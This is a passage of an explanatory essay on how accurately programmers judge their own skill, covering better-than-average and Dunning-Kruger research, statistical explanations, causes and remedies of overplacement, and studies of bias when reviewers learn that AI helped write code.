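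Of the 23 students who answered, 11 were wrong about which technique had worked best for them. For example, suppose a student finds 57% of the faults by code reading and 83% with equivalence partitioning, but believes that code reading worked better. If they rely on code reading, they will find 26 percentage points fewer faults than with equivalence partitioning. The average difference for the 11 students was 31 points.

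The first experiment was a little unfair to the students because they wrote their own tests but then ran a set that the researchers supplied, so they never saw what their own tests would have caught. Vegas and colleagues fixed this when they repeated the study with the next year's class, but 19 of 37 students were still wrong about which method worked best for them. On average, the method those students chose scored 25 points lower than their best one. Across both years, half of the 60 students chose the wrong method. Guessing would have been wrong up to two thirds of the time, so the students seem to have known only a little about their own results.

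One possible reason is that the students went by how many defects they had reported. That number can mislead because it may include false alarms or count the same fault twice, and it leaves out failures the student overlooked. Their answers also seemed to reflect how well they thought they had applied each method, but not which method they liked best or found easiest.

The mistakes didn't favour any one method, and the question didn't ask students how good they were at testing in general, so the study is evidence of poor self-knowledge but not of inflated self-ratings. Experienced testers may do better than these students, but only if they learn on the job what they missed. Developers often find out eventually, when a user reports a bug, but by then they may have forgotten how they tested the code.

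### When programmers judged themselves well

In one experiment, programmers judged their own performance fairly accurately. *High Expectations* (2024) tested cannabis users who wrote programs in two sessions, one sober and one while high. After the second session, they compared how well they had done on interview-style questions in the two sessions. 63% thought they had done worse while high, and 17% thought they had done better. The perceived difference had a correlation of 0.59 with the real one, about twice the correlation for self-rated skill in Jørgensen's study.

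A general belief that cannabis makes people worse at programming couldn't produce that correlation by itself, because everyone would then have given much the same answer. The participants may have been going partly by how intoxicated they felt, but that would still have been useful information. They also had an easier question to answer than most people in these studies, because they only had to compare their own performance on similar problems a short time apart, not judge themselves against other programmers. Like the other correlations, this one can't rule out that they all somewhat overestimated how well they had done.

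*Correlates of Programmer Efficacy and Their Link to Experience* (2023), which measured programmers' brain activity and eye movements as they worked, also found that their estimates of their own ability had at least a medium correlation with their performance. Performance had a correlation of only 0.15 with years of programming and 0.42 with the number of programming languages a person knew. Among the 26 professionals, time spent on pure programming was almost unrelated to performance (0.06). Self-ratings are therefore a weak guide to skill, but they may be a better one than years of experience.

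The contrast with Vegas's students probably comes from whether programmers can see their mistakes. Someone stuck on an interview question knows it, just as a student knows which quiz questions they guessed. A tester doesn't see the faults their tests missed, and a developer who has stored passwords badly still has a working login page. Programmers are likely to be most overconfident about mistakes like these, because the code gives no sign that anything is wrong.

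## When most people can reasonably think themselves above average

Even if almost 70% of the developers in a survey call themselves above average, their ratings may be reasonable. "Average" has more than one meaning, and people who are unsure how good they are can have good reason to rate themselves highly. Psychologists also dispute whether the weakest performers are especially bad at recognizing their own failings, or whether statistical effects alone would produce the same pattern.

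### Nine out of ten above the mean

Suppose nine programmers score 10 on a test and one scores 0. The mean is 9, so nine of the ten are above average. *Overconfidence?* (Benoît and Dubra, 2007) uses a similar example to show why researchers should compare people with the median (the middle score), which at most half of a group can beat.

Most developers may make fewer mistakes than the mean, because a few very error-prone developers can raise it. Most may also be less productive than the mean, because a few very productive people can raise that too. The Stack Overflow survey didn't define which quality or which kind of average it meant, so some of the high self-ratings could be reasonable, but nobody can tell how many.

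People seem to notice when a skill is lopsided. In *People believe that they are prototypically good or bad* (Roy, Liersch and Broomell, 2013), 55 psychology students rated themselves on ten skills and said how each skill is spread among people in general. They rated themselves highly on skills they thought most people have, such as tying shoes, and poorly on skills they thought few people have, such as magic tricks. This may explain their ratings, but it doesn't make them right, because the instructions defined 50 as being better than half of other people, which is a comparison with the median.

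### Why the chances have to average out

Benoît and Dubra's main objection applies even if everyone takes "average" to mean the median. They imagine equal numbers of bad, middling and good drivers, whose chances of causing an accident in a given period are 80%, 40% and zero. At first, nobody knows which kind of driver they are.

In a group of 150, we'd expect 90 to get through the period without causing an accident: all 50 good drivers, 30 middling ones and 10 bad ones. A driver with a clean record therefore has a 50 in 90 chance (56%) of being in the best third. All 90 can reasonably say they are probably better than most, even though they make up 60% of the group and some of them are wrong. A programmer whose changes have never brought down a live system has similar evidence of their skill.

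The share of people who can reasonably think themselves above average is limited. Imagine that 100 programmers each state their chance of being in the top half. Exactly 50 of them are, so if their stated chances are right on average, those chances must add up to 50. More generally, the stated chances of being in the top share *t* must average *t*. Suppose a share *x* of the group each give themselves a chance of at least *q*. They contribute at least *qx* to the average, and nobody else can contribute less than zero, so *qx* can't be more than *t*.

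Benoît and Dubra (2011) proved general results in *Apparent Overconfidence* from which this condition follows. The condition is sufficient as well as necessary, so if *qx* is no more than *t*, some set of reasonable beliefs would produce the data.

| Claim | Share of people who make it | Highest chance they could all reasonably hold |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm in the top half" | 70% | 71% |
| "I'm in the top 5%" | 10% | 50% |
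| "I'm in the top 5%" | 32% | 16% |
| "I'm in the top 5%" | 42% | 12% |

70% of developers could each be fairly confident of being in the top half without the group being overconfident. But at most 10% can reasonably think they have at least an even chance of being in the top 5%. At the two Bay Area companies that Dunning described, 32% and 42% of the engineers placed themselves in the top 5%. Uncertainty about their own skill can't explain this unless they meant something unusual by their answers. Benoît and Dubra point out that on some definitions even 99% of people could put themselves in the top 1%, for instance if each person named their single most likely position, however unlikely it was. But few engineers would say they were in the top 5% if they thought they had only a 12% chance of being there.

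The other answers make the Stack Overflow figures harder to explain as reasonable self-assessment. About 20% of respondents called themselves average, which presumably means they saw about a 50% chance of being in the top half. Even if the 10% or so who rated themselves below average put their chance at zero, the remaining 70% could average only 57% if the overall average is to be 50%. About a quarter of all respondents chose "far above average". If they were 80% sure of being in the top half, those who chose "a little above average" could average at most 44%, which is lower than the chance presumed for respondents who called themselves average.

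That calculation depends on guesses about what people meant, and the respondents may really have been better than the developers they had in mind. The survey is therefore weak evidence of overplacement, much weaker than the top-5% claims.

### Betting on a place in the top half

If researchers ask people to bet, they don't have to guess what people mean. Benoît, Dubra and Moore recruited 134 people to take an easy quiz of 20 maths and logic questions for *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?* (2013). Beforehand, each person chose between winning $10 if they scored in the top half and winning $10 if they drew a blue poker chip from a bag. The choice came in three versions with different odds and targets, and the results cover the 129 people who answered all three.

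| Bet on the quiz | Chance of a blue chip | Share who bet on themselves | Most that reasonable beliefs allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 50% | 74% | 100% |
| Top half | 60% | 64% | 83% |
| Top 30% | 50% | 52% | 60% |

All three results are within the limits. A survey would have found that 74% of people put themselves in the top half, but some of them preferred the chip when its odds rose by only ten points, so they can't have been very sure that they belonged there.

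A stricter test uses the quiz results. People who prefer a bet to a 50% chance of winning should win the bet at least half the time. Only 33% of those who bet on reaching the top 30% reached it, and a result that low would occur less than 1% of the time if their beliefs had been reasonable. Those who preferred the top-half bet to a 60% chance won it 55% of the time, a shortfall that could be bad luck.

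In a second experiment, 74 students stated their chance of finishing in the top half, under a payment rule that rewarded honest answers. The average should have been 50%, or up to 52% because of rounding, but it was 67%. Students who had answered all five practice questions correctly gave themselves a 71% chance on average, and 71% of them finished in the top half. Those who had answered three or four correctly were almost as confident, at 68% and 69%, but only 36% and 41% of them finished in the top half.

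This is real evidence of overplacement, though it has weaknesses. Overstating one's chance by 30 points in the second experiment cost less than 54 cents on average, so students who liked betting on themselves lost little by doing so. The first quiz was also so easy that 33 people tied on 19 out of 20, and the researchers had to count only some of them as in the top 30%. If a quiz does a poor job of separating people by ability and they don't know that, their bets will look overconfident even when they have judged their own ability well.

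Benoît and colleagues cite two other experiments with proper tests that found overplacement and two that didn't, and they consider the size and frequency of overplacement unsettled. This research doesn't eliminate the better-than-average effect, but it means the usual surveys exaggerate how much of it is error.

### Why easy work makes people feel superior

Moore and Healy ran one of the experiments that found no general overplacement, and their model explains why people rank themselves too high on some tasks and too low on others. In the model, a person's score depends both on how easy the quiz is for everyone and on that person's own skill and luck. Someone who has just finished a quiz has a rough idea of their score but can't tell how much of it is due to the quiz's difficulty.

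Suppose Ana expects everyone, including herself, to score *m*, and then comes away with the impression that she scored *y*. Let *S* be the variance (a measure of uncertainty) in how easy the quiz is, *L* the variance in a person's own skill and luck, and *E* the variance of the error in her impression. Her best guesses are:

- Her own score: *m* + (*y* − *m*) × (*S* + *L*) / (*S* + *L* + *E*)
- Somebody else's score: *m* + (*y* − *m*) × *S* / (*S* + *L* + *E*)

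The second fraction is smaller because Ana's own skill and luck tell her nothing about a colleague's. If *m* is 5 out of 10 and the variances are 3, 3 and 2, she moves three quarters of the way from 5 towards her impression when she guesses her own score, but only three eighths of the way when she guesses a colleague's. Now suppose that she gets the same score as everyone else and that her impression of it is accurate:

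| | Easy quiz | Hard quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's real score | 9 | 1 |
| Ana's guess about herself | 8 | 2 |
| Ana's guess about a colleague | 6.5 | 3.5 |

After the easy quiz, she underestimates her score by a point but still thinks she is 1.5 points ahead of her colleagues. After the hard one, she overestimates her score by a point but thinks she is 1.5 points behind. She uses the same formulas both times, so the difference doesn't come from vanity or modesty. Moore and Healy don't think people calculate like this. Their predictions only require people to adjust their expectations in the right direction, and to adjust them less for others than for themselves.

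Eighty-two people each took 18 ten-question trivia quizzes to test the model. Before the quizzes, they expected on average to score 5.36 and expected others to score the same.

| Average result | Easy quizzes | Medium quizzes | Hard quizzes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real score | 8.86 | 5.92 | 0.71 |
| Overestimation of own score | −0.22 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| Overplacement compared with another person | 0.48 | 0.04 | −1.36 |

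The last row subtracts any real difference between the two people. Participants didn't noticeably improve at any of this over the 18 rounds, even though they saw the correct answers and another person's score each round.

The model predicts that people will rank themselves too low at programming while they find it hard, and too high once it has become easier than they expected. Roy and colleagues mention a 1999 study in which people rated themselves below average at programming and juggling. Moore and Healy describe the same change among drivers, who think they are worse than average as beginners and better than average with experience. The model would also explain why new developers in the Stack Overflow survey were less likely than others to call themselves above average.

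The model also predicts different errors for different parts of the job. On routine web forms, developers should overrate their rank but not their results. On encryption or code that runs in parallel, they should overrate their results but assume other people would do better. When asked about their general competence, most developers probably think of their routine work, which would raise their self-ratings.

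But the model predicts overplacement only when people know much less about others than about themselves. Developers who review each other's code every week should have a good idea of what their colleagues can do, so they should overplace themselves less than strangers in a survey. The Bay Area engineers compared themselves with people at their own company and still made some of the most inflated claims on record, so poor information probably doesn't fully explain their overplacement.

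### A Dunning-Kruger pattern without any special blindness

The Dunning-Kruger effect has a similar statistical explanation. Suppose every programmer, good or bad, places themselves according to the same rule, with random errors of the same typical size:

self-placed percentile = 60 + 0.29 × (real percentile − 50)

The 60 represents mild general optimism, since an accurate group would average 50. The 0.29 is the correlation between self-rated and measured skill among Jørgensen's developers. Using it as a slope assumes self-placements are as spread out as real percentiles. If they are more bunched together, which is likely, the slope is even flatter.

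| Quarter of programmers | Average real percentile | Average self-placement | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 12.5 | 49 | 37 too high |
| Second | 37.5 | 56 | 19 too high |
| Third | 62.5 | 64 | 1 too high |
| Highest | 87.5 | 71 | 17 too low |

The weak programmers in this example have as much insight into their own rank as the strong ones, even though the pattern looks just like the Dunning-Kruger effect. Everyone knows a little about their own rank and is slightly too optimistic. The flattening is called regression to the mean. When two measures are only loosely related, people who are extreme on one tend to be closer to the middle on the other. The optimism makes the errors lopsided. If the 60 were 50, the lowest quarter would rate themselves 27 points too high and the highest quarter 27 points too low.

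Krueger and Mueller (2002), in *Unskilled, unaware, or both?*, proposed this combination of regression and general optimism. They found that the errors of high and low scorers were no longer lopsided once they removed either regression or optimism from their data. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, emphasise that the ends of the scale also matter. Someone at the 2nd percentile can overestimate their rank by up to 98 places but underestimate it by at most two.

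Many studies make the pattern stronger still by using the same test both to sort people by skill and to calculate how far they overestimated themselves. Suppose a programmer who usually scores 6 out of 10 predicts a 6, but has a bad day and scores 4. Those two points of bad luck put them in a lower group and also make them look overconfident. Feld, Sauermann and De Grip (2017), in *Estimating the Relationship between Skill and Overconfidence*, calculate how large this distortion can be. If luck accounts for half of the variation in scores, each extra point on the test will appear to reduce overestimation by half a point, even if skill and overconfidence are unrelated.

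### Separate tests for skill and error

The remedy is to sort people with one test and measure their errors with another. Krueger and Mueller did this and found no Dunning-Kruger effect. Feld and colleagues object that the tests were too unreliable to show whether the effect exists, since people's scores on the two difficult tests correlated at only 0.17. Sorting people with such a noisy test would hide a real effect.

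Feld and colleagues had better data, from economics students who predicted an exam grade, on a scale from 0 to 10, four weeks before the exam. For 67 students, they also used grades from the previous year as a separate measure of skill. With the usual method, each extra grade point was associated with 0.77 points less overestimation. With the separate measure, the figure fell to 0.60. Their regression implies that students near the bottom in skill overestimated their grades by about 1.8 points (the paper's text gives 1.4), while those near the top underestimated theirs by 0.2.

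Dunning (2022) cites this result in *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents* as evidence that the effect survives the correction. It does, but the simple rule also predicts the effect that remains. The figure of 0.60 means that when a student's real skill rose by one grade point, their prediction rose by only 0.40, so overrating fell by 0.60. Under the rule for programmers, a rise of one percentile in real skill raises self-placement by only 0.29 percentiles, so overrating falls by 0.71. Separate tests remove the distortion from luck on one exam, but they can't remove the regression that comes from people knowing little about their own skill. McIntosh and Della Sala (2022) made this argument in their reply to Dunning, *Overconfident defenders of the Dunning-Kruger effect*.

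To show a special blindness, researchers need evidence that weak performers judge themselves less accurately than the general rule predicts. Gignac and Zajenkowski tested in 2020 whether less intelligent people's self-estimates were more scattered around the line. They found almost no relationship between measured intelligence and the size of the errors, with a correlation of −0.05. Hiller (2023), in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, argues that this result comes from how they recoded their data, so it isn't decisive.

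In *Skill and self-knowledge*, McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022) gave 151 students and graduates 48 visual puzzles to measure their skill, then another 90 on which they rated their confidence after every answer. At the end, the participants estimated their overall score and rank. As usual, less skilled participants tended to overrate their rank more, with a correlation of −0.57 between skill and overrating.

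Ratings for individual puzzles showed that weak solvers were worse than strong solvers at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, but only by as much as one would expect from how little they understood the puzzles. They were also less confident than strong solvers, though not by enough to match how badly they had done. In the statistical model that best fitted the data, differences in performance accounted for the whole pattern.

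Dunning also cites two studies by Jansen and colleagues, each with over 3,500 people, in which the data best fitted a model where poor performers were worse at judging whether their answers were correct. McIntosh and Della Sala reply that this model fitted only slightly better, and only for the very best and worst performers. Dunning also describes a class of 95 medical students learning to resuscitate patients. Of the 36 who failed, only three realised it before watching a video of themselves. This isn't clear evidence that poor performers are especially bad at judging themselves, because a student who knew only that most people pass would sensibly expect to pass, and would be wrong if they failed.

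The two sides agree on one kind of genuine overconfidence, which comes from applying a wrong rule that people believe is right. For example, some people are confident that £100 will grow to £200 in 20 years at 5% compound interest, because they add £5 a year. The correct answer is £265. Programming has plenty of similar wrong rules. A developer who thinks that checking the start of a file's path keeps users inside a permitted folder will be as sure of their insecure program as another developer is of a secure one.

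Dunning also argues that the misjudgements have consequences whatever their cause. If programmers follow the rule above and their self-placements are as spread out as their real ranks, those who put themselves at the 90th percentile will on average be at about the 59th, and those who put themselves at the 30th will be at about the 41st. An employer should therefore treat both high and low self-ratings as weak evidence of skill.

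## Psychological and workplace causes of inflated self-ratings

Statistical effects and limited information explain much of what looks like inflated self-rating, but probably not why a third or more of the engineers at a company would place themselves in the top 5%. Psychologists have proposed several other causes, but most of their experiments used students or hobbyists, so how well each cause applies to programmers depends on how closely the experiment resembles programming.

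### Ten minutes of logic training

Kruger and Dunning (1999) give the best-known explanation in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*. They argue that people often need the same knowledge to do a task well and to judge whether they have done it well. Someone who doesn't know a rule of grammar, for example, will break it without noticing. On tests of humour, grammar and logic at Cornell University, students in the lowest quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 62nd.

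Regression to the mean could produce much of that gap, so Kruger and Dunning also ran an experiment in which they changed what people knew after the test. They gave 140 students ten logic puzzles, each with four cards and a rule. For example, the cards might show A, 7, B and 4, with the rule that any card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the other. The student has to say which cards to turn over to test the rule. The answer is A and 4, because a vowel behind the 4 would break the rule, but people often choose A and 7.

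After the students had estimated their scores, a random half spent about ten minutes learning how to solve such puzzles, while the others did an unrelated task. Everyone then marked their own answers as right or wrong and estimated their scores again. Students in the lowest quarter had solved an average of 0.3 puzzles out of ten.

| Students in the lowest quarter | With training | Without training |
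|---|---|---|
| First estimate of their score | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| Second estimate of their score | 1.0 | 6.3 |
| Own answers they marked accurately | 9.3 out of 10 | 3.5 out of 10 |

Regression can't explain the change, because the scores were already fixed. But the puzzles suited the theory unusually well, because all ten tested the same piece of logic. The weakest students had probably applied one wrong rule throughout, so learning the right one exposed all their mistakes at once. Even after learning how badly they had done, they didn't know how much better other people had done, and on average they placed their scores at the 32nd percentile, when the lowest quarter's real position was the 13th.

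A developer who learns that `/safedir/../secrets` leads outside the permitted folder can likewise see that every check they wrote without allowing for this is wrong. But a large program depends on hundreds of unrelated rules, and learning one won't show the developer their mistakes about the rest.

Kruger and Dunning also say that their theory doesn't fit skills like golf, where a player can see a bad shot. Programming is partly like golf, because a crash or a compiler error is hard to miss. Missing knowledge should therefore inflate programmers' confidence most in areas like security and rare failures, and least in syntax. Strickroth's students fit this prediction, since they judged their syntax more accurately than their programs' correctness. Their judgement also improved when they retook a test, but having seen the test before may have helped.

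In another of the Cornell studies, students from the lowest and highest quarters graded five classmates' grammar tests. The grades the weaker students gave correlated at 0.37 with the real scores, compared with 0.66 for the stronger students. The stronger students then raised their estimates of their own rank, while the weaker ones didn't lower theirs. If the same is true of code review, a weak developer could read a colleague's better code every week without realising it is better. This study had only 36 students, though, and grading a grammar test is simpler than reviewing code.

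Missing knowledge may still explain little of why people usually overrate themselves. Before their study of visual puzzles, McIntosh and colleagues tested people on pointing at a dot and remembering where it had been. Those who did badly also had less insight into their errors, but their overestimation came mainly from the poor performance itself.

### A hundred dollars for a correct guess

In *Why the unskilled are unaware*, Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues (2008) tested whether weak performers know how badly they have done but don't want to admit it. They gave 57 students a 20-question logic test, then offered some of them $100 for guessing their score exactly, or a smaller prize for coming within 5%. Nobody won the $100, and only two won the smaller prize. The offer made no significant difference to the students' accuracy. Students in the lowest quarter placed themselves at the 59th percentile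 on average, when they were at the 14th.

The researchers also went to a shooting competition, where 46 people took a ten-question test on guns and gun safety. They had an average of 34.5 years' experience with firearms but overestimated their scores by about two questions. Some could double their $5 payment by judging their answers accurately, but if anything, the offer made the least knowledgeable people more overconfident.

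These groups were too small to rule out a modest effect of money. But if people were knowingly exaggerating, $100 should have made an obvious difference, so most of them probably believed what they said. They could still have deceived themselves before the money was offered, and an offer made after the test might not undo that.

### Four ways to be a good programmer

People can also rate themselves highly by choosing a standard that suits them. In 1989, Dunning, Meyerowitz and Holzberg found that students rated themselves most generously on traits that could describe many kinds of behaviour. "Sensitive", for example, leaves more room for interpretation than "neat". The students rated themselves less generously when the researchers limited which criteria students could use.

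*Idiosyncratic trait definitions* describes five later studies of how people define traits such as dominance. People who called themselves dominant tended to define dominance by its desirable aspects, while those who didn't tended to stress its undesirable ones. When the researchers led participants to describe themselves more flatteringly, the participants tended to do so by changing their definition of the trait.

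"Good programmer" is vague enough that developers can define it by their own strengths. One may think mainly of speed, others of elegant code, reliability or knowledge of the latest tools. If these four qualities were unrelated, about 6% of developers, or (1/2)⁴, would be in the bottom half on all of them. The other 94% could each name a quality on which they really were above the median. Coincidentally, 94% of college professors in a 1977 survey said they did above-average work. Dunning, Leuenberger and Sherman (1995) cite that survey as an example of inflated self-views and consider self-serving definitions of success crucial in producing such views.

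The same reasoning can apply to the engineers' claims about the top 5%. With *n* unrelated qualities, the share of people in the top 5% on at least one is 1 − 0.95^*n*.

| Unrelated qualities to choose from | Above the median on at least one | In the top 5% on at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% |
| 2 | 75% | 10% |
| 4 | 94% | 19% |
| 8 | 99.6% | 34% |
| 11 | 99.95% | 43% |

Two qualities could explain why almost 70% of Stack Overflow's users rated themselves above average. Explaining the Bay Area figures of 32% and 42% would take about eight and eleven qualities respectively, or more if developers who are good at one thing tend to be good at others. Those engineers also rated themselves on skill and quality of work, which excludes some qualities, such as speed. Vague standards may therefore account for most of the Stack Overflow result but probably only part of the Bay Area one.

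None of these experiments used programmers. The nearest evidence from programming is that the cannabis users judged their answers to specific interview questions more accurately than Jørgensen's developers judged their general skill, but the cannabis users' question was also easier in other ways. Researchers could test this directly by asking some developers whether they are above average at programming and others whether fewer of their changes than average needed a fix within a month.

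### Comparing without looking at others

When people are asked to compare themselves with others, they may think mostly about themselves. A developer who fixes most bugs within an hour might conclude that they are better than average, without considering that their colleagues work just as fast. Justin Kruger proposed this explanation in *Lake Wobegon be gone!* (1999). *Both better and worse than others depending on difficulty* (2022), a replication of the study, explains that people start from their own skill and don't adjust enough for everyone else's. They therefore rate themselves too high on things they do well and too low on things they do badly.

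Moore and Healy's model makes the same prediction because people know less about others than about themselves. Self-focused people, by contrast, neglect information about others even when they have it. This difference matters for programmers, who can often read their colleagues' code.

*The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation* (Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues, 2019) combined 291 samples, totaling more than 950,000 participants. Its effect size is the average gap between people's ratings of themselves and of an average person, divided by the standard deviation of that gap. The last column of the table below converts it into the share of people who would rate themselves above average if the gaps followed a bell curve.

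| What people rated | Effect size | Share above average |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.78 | 78% |
| Personality traits | 0.89 | 81% |
| Abilities | 0.51 | 70% |
| Easy abilities | 1.10 | 86% |
| Hard abilities | −0.52 | 30% |

The figure for abilities is about the same as the share of Stack Overflow's users who rated themselves above average, so programmers don't seem to be unusually vain. But the figure may be too high, because studies that find an effect are more likely to be published. Most of the researchers' corrections for this made little difference, but the most severe one reduced the effect for abilities to 0.09.

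The last two rows come from only seven samples, but they show how strongly difficulty matters. Programming is a standard example of a hard ability for people in general, most of whom can't program. Working developers, though, probably find most of their daily tasks fairly easy, so their self-ratings should look more like those in the fourth row.

Self-focus doesn't explain the whole effect. If it did, the effect should mostly disappear when people rate themselves and the average person separately, because that makes them think about both. In studies that did this, the effect size was still 0.70, against 0.91 when people compared themselves with the average directly. Zell and colleagues also cite research in which people rated even randomly chosen strangers above average. Some of the effect may therefore come from a tendency to view any individual more favourably than an abstract average.

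### Wanting to be good at it

People also like to think well of themselves. In one experiment described by Zell and colleagues, researchers took the ratings participants had given themselves and presented them as the average person's, and participants still rated themselves higher. In another, people rated themselves more favourably compared with others after hearing that they had done badly on an intelligence test. A lack of information does not easily explain either result, though people may also seek out positive facts about themselves to protect a view they already hold.

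*Unskilled and Don't Want to Be Aware of It* (Kim, Chiu and Bregant, 2015) tested motive more directly. After participants solved visual puns, the researchers varied how much the task seemed to reflect on them, then asked how well they had done. Low scorers overrated themselves less when the task seemed to matter less. They had already finished the puzzles, so a difference in skill can't explain the change. This suggests that the people who overrated themselves despite Ehrlinger's $100 incentive might have judged themselves more accurately if they had cared less about being logical.

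Programming is a career and often a hobby for the people in the surveys, so they probably care a lot about being good at it, though this is an inference from experiments on students and other groups. In Zell and colleagues' data, the better-than-average effect is smaller in older groups, falling from 0.88 at age 20 to 0.66 at 45, but self-ratings among Stack Overflow's users rose during the first ten years of experience. Real improvement and growing familiarity with the work explain that rise better than a general wish to feel superior does.

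### Chess players who know their ratings

If poor feedback were the main cause of inflated self-ratings, people with excellent feedback should judge themselves well. Tournament chess players offer a good test because every rated game produces a clear result and changes a public rating. Heck, Benjamin and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback*, surveyed 3,388 players in 22 countries who had competed in tournaments for an average of nearly 19 years.

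On average, the players said their true ability was 89 points above their rating. By the formula given earlier for Codeforces ratings, which resemble those in chess, a player who really was 89 points better than their rating would have an expected score of about 62% against an opponent with the same rating. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unflattering Facts Don’t Dent Positive Self-Assessments*, about 60% of players thought their rating was too low, four times as many as thought it was too high.

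Some of these players could have been right, since ratings take time to catch up when a player improves. But a year later, only 11.3% of the overconfident players had reached the rating they claimed to deserve. Others may have improved but played too few games for their ratings to show it, though this is unlikely to explain such a low figure. The lowest-rated players overestimated themselves most, while the top players judged themselves accurately.

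Poor feedback therefore can't be the only cause of overconfidence, but it may still make it worse. The chess study had no comparison group of equally experienced players without ratings. Ehrlinger and colleagues provide a rough one in their study of 58 students at a debating tournament, where nobody learned any results until after six rounds. The debaters thought they had won 75% of their matches but had won 47%. Their 28-point error was more than twice the chess players' 12. The two groups were answering different questions, so this is only weak evidence that ratings help.

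Programmers' feedback is usually closer to the debaters'. A bug may surface months after somebody wrote it, in code that several people have changed since. Even when developers hear about a failure, they can blame it on an unclear request, a faulty library or a rushed deadline. Kruger and Dunning make the general point that success needs skill, effort and perhaps luck, so the absence of any one of them can explain a failure. They also point out that people seldom criticise each other's abilities openly.

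The feedback programmers get at work can be misleading. Job grades were a poor guide to skill at the companies Jørgensen's team studied, but a senior grade still gave weak developers some reason to think highly of themselves. According to *Why People Fail to Recognize Their Own Incompetence*, people judge their performance partly by what they already believe about their skill. A developer with a senior title may therefore assume that code is good because they wrote it.

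Even people who know their skill level can be too optimistic about what they will do next. *Unskilled and optimistic* describes an earlier study in which chess and poker players predicted their results before a tournament. They overestimated how well they would do, and the weaker players were the most overconfident. A developer might likewise remember that their last three projects ran late and still expect the next one to finish on time.

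Codeforces would be a good place to repeat the chess study with programmers, because its users also have public ratings based on many contests. Such a study would measure only contest skill, however, and contest programmers get much faster feedback than most developers.

### Seventeen bugs in thirteen statements

In *The Psychology of Computer Programming* (1971), Gerald Weinberg proposed a cause specific to programming. He argued that programmers who see their code as an extension of themselves won't look hard for its faults, because each fault feels like a personal failing. His remedy, "egoless programming", was for colleagues to read each other's code routinely and treat bugs as a normal part of the work. He described a programmer who, after a colleague found 17 bugs in 13 statements of his code, spent the day telling people about it.

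Weinberg's evidence was mostly stories like this one, and there is still little direct evidence that attachment to code makes programmers overrate it. Kim and colleagues' experiment supports the general idea, since people judged their work more accurately when it seemed to matter less to them. But engineers on the Personal Software Process course caught most of their coding defects by reviewing their own code, so attachment evidently doesn't stop programmers from finding many of their own mistakes when a course requires them to look. They might have found more in a stranger's code, but we can't tell from the course data.

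Code review can also help for reasons unrelated to ego. A colleague may know a rule the author doesn't, or may notice a missing case because they haven't spent all day thinking about the others. To isolate the effect of attachment, researchers could have developers review code that they wrongly believe to be their own, or their own code under another person's name.

### What has improved people's judgement

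Teaching people the skill itself has some of the best experimental support for correcting inflated self-ratings, at least for a narrow skill like the card puzzles. Giving people specific criteria also lowers their self-ratings. For programmers, that could mean asking whether they can prevent a particular kind of attack instead of whether they are good at security.

People may also rate themselves less generously when they expect to explain themselves. Ehrlinger and colleagues cite earlier studies in which students were less overconfident about quiz answers they expected to discuss with a group, and less flattering about their own work when they were accountable for the rating. Ehrlinger's team expected little benefit for weak performers, and tested this with 42 students, some of whom thought they would have to justify their self-ratings in an interview. Across the whole study, the lowest-scoring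 quarter still placed themselves at the 64th percentile, when they were at the 17th.

Showing people the right answers doesn't always correct their self-ratings, and it made no noticeable difference in Moore and Healy's quizzes. *Flawed Self-Assessment*, a review of research on health, education and work, reports that others sometimes predict a person's results better than that person does. The poor match between job grades and test scores suggests that it matters who is asked. A colleague who regularly reviews someone's code should be a better judge than a manager who only sees whether projects finish on time.

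Researchers don't appear to have tested any of these remedies in a controlled trial with working programmers. They could run an inexpensive one by building on Vegas's experiment with testing methods. They would plant known faults in a program, have developers test it, and then show a random half of the developers which faults they had missed. If this feedback works, that half should predict their results on the next program more accurately than the other half.

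## How programmers judge AI's code and their own work with AI

Programmers who overrate their own work may also underrate an AI's. Researchers have tested for bias against AI's code mainly by showing people the same code under different labels. Other experiments have asked people how much AI helped them and compared their answers with measured results.

### Who loses marks when AI has helped

In 2025, Gai, Hou and Tu had 1,026 engineers at a large Chinese technology company review identical Python code. Some were told that the code's author had used an AI assistant, and others that the author hadn't. *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* (Çıtak, 2025) reports that the engineers rated the author's competence at an average of 6.80 on an 11-point scale when told the author hadn't used AI and 6.18 when told the author had, a drop of about 9%. Their ratings of the code itself averaged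 7.02 and 6.90, which isn't a significant difference.

So the engineers marked down the author, but not noticeably the code. Part of that may be reasonable. If an assistant wrote half of a function, the function is weaker evidence of its author's skill, however good it is. But that can't explain why the penalty varied so much with who wrote the code and who reviewed it:

| Comparison | Drop in competence rating when AI had helped |
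|---|---|
| All reviewers and authors | 0.62 |
| Male author | 0.41 |
| Female author | 0.83 |
| Reviewers who had used the company's AI assistant | Not significant |
| Reviewers who hadn't used it | 0.90 |
| Men who hadn't used it, reviewing a woman's code | 1.79 |

The penalty came almost entirely from reviewers who, like most engineers at the company, hadn't used the assistant. They may have been prejudiced against it or unaware of how much work it leaves to the author. The experiment doesn't show whether they also overrated their own skill.

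In a separate survey, engineers who expected their manager to think less of them for using AI were less likely to use it. Those who do use it have a reason to hide it, which would lead researchers to mistake more AI-written code in public projects for human code.

### A junior title did more harm than an AI label

The penalty may fade once most reviewers use AI themselves. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* with 447 Microsoft engineers, 98% of whom used AI to generate code. Each engineer reviewed four pieces of code. The researchers randomly varied whether the description said that AI had helped, and whether the author was a "Level 1" engineer or a much more senior "Principal" engineer.

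The AI label had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or its author. The estimated effect on the author's competence rating was −0.03 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.13 to 0.06. On the same scale, the penalty at the Chinese company would be about −0.28. But raters scored the same code 0.15 standard deviations higher, and its author's competence 0.18 higher, when a Principal engineer had supposedly written it.

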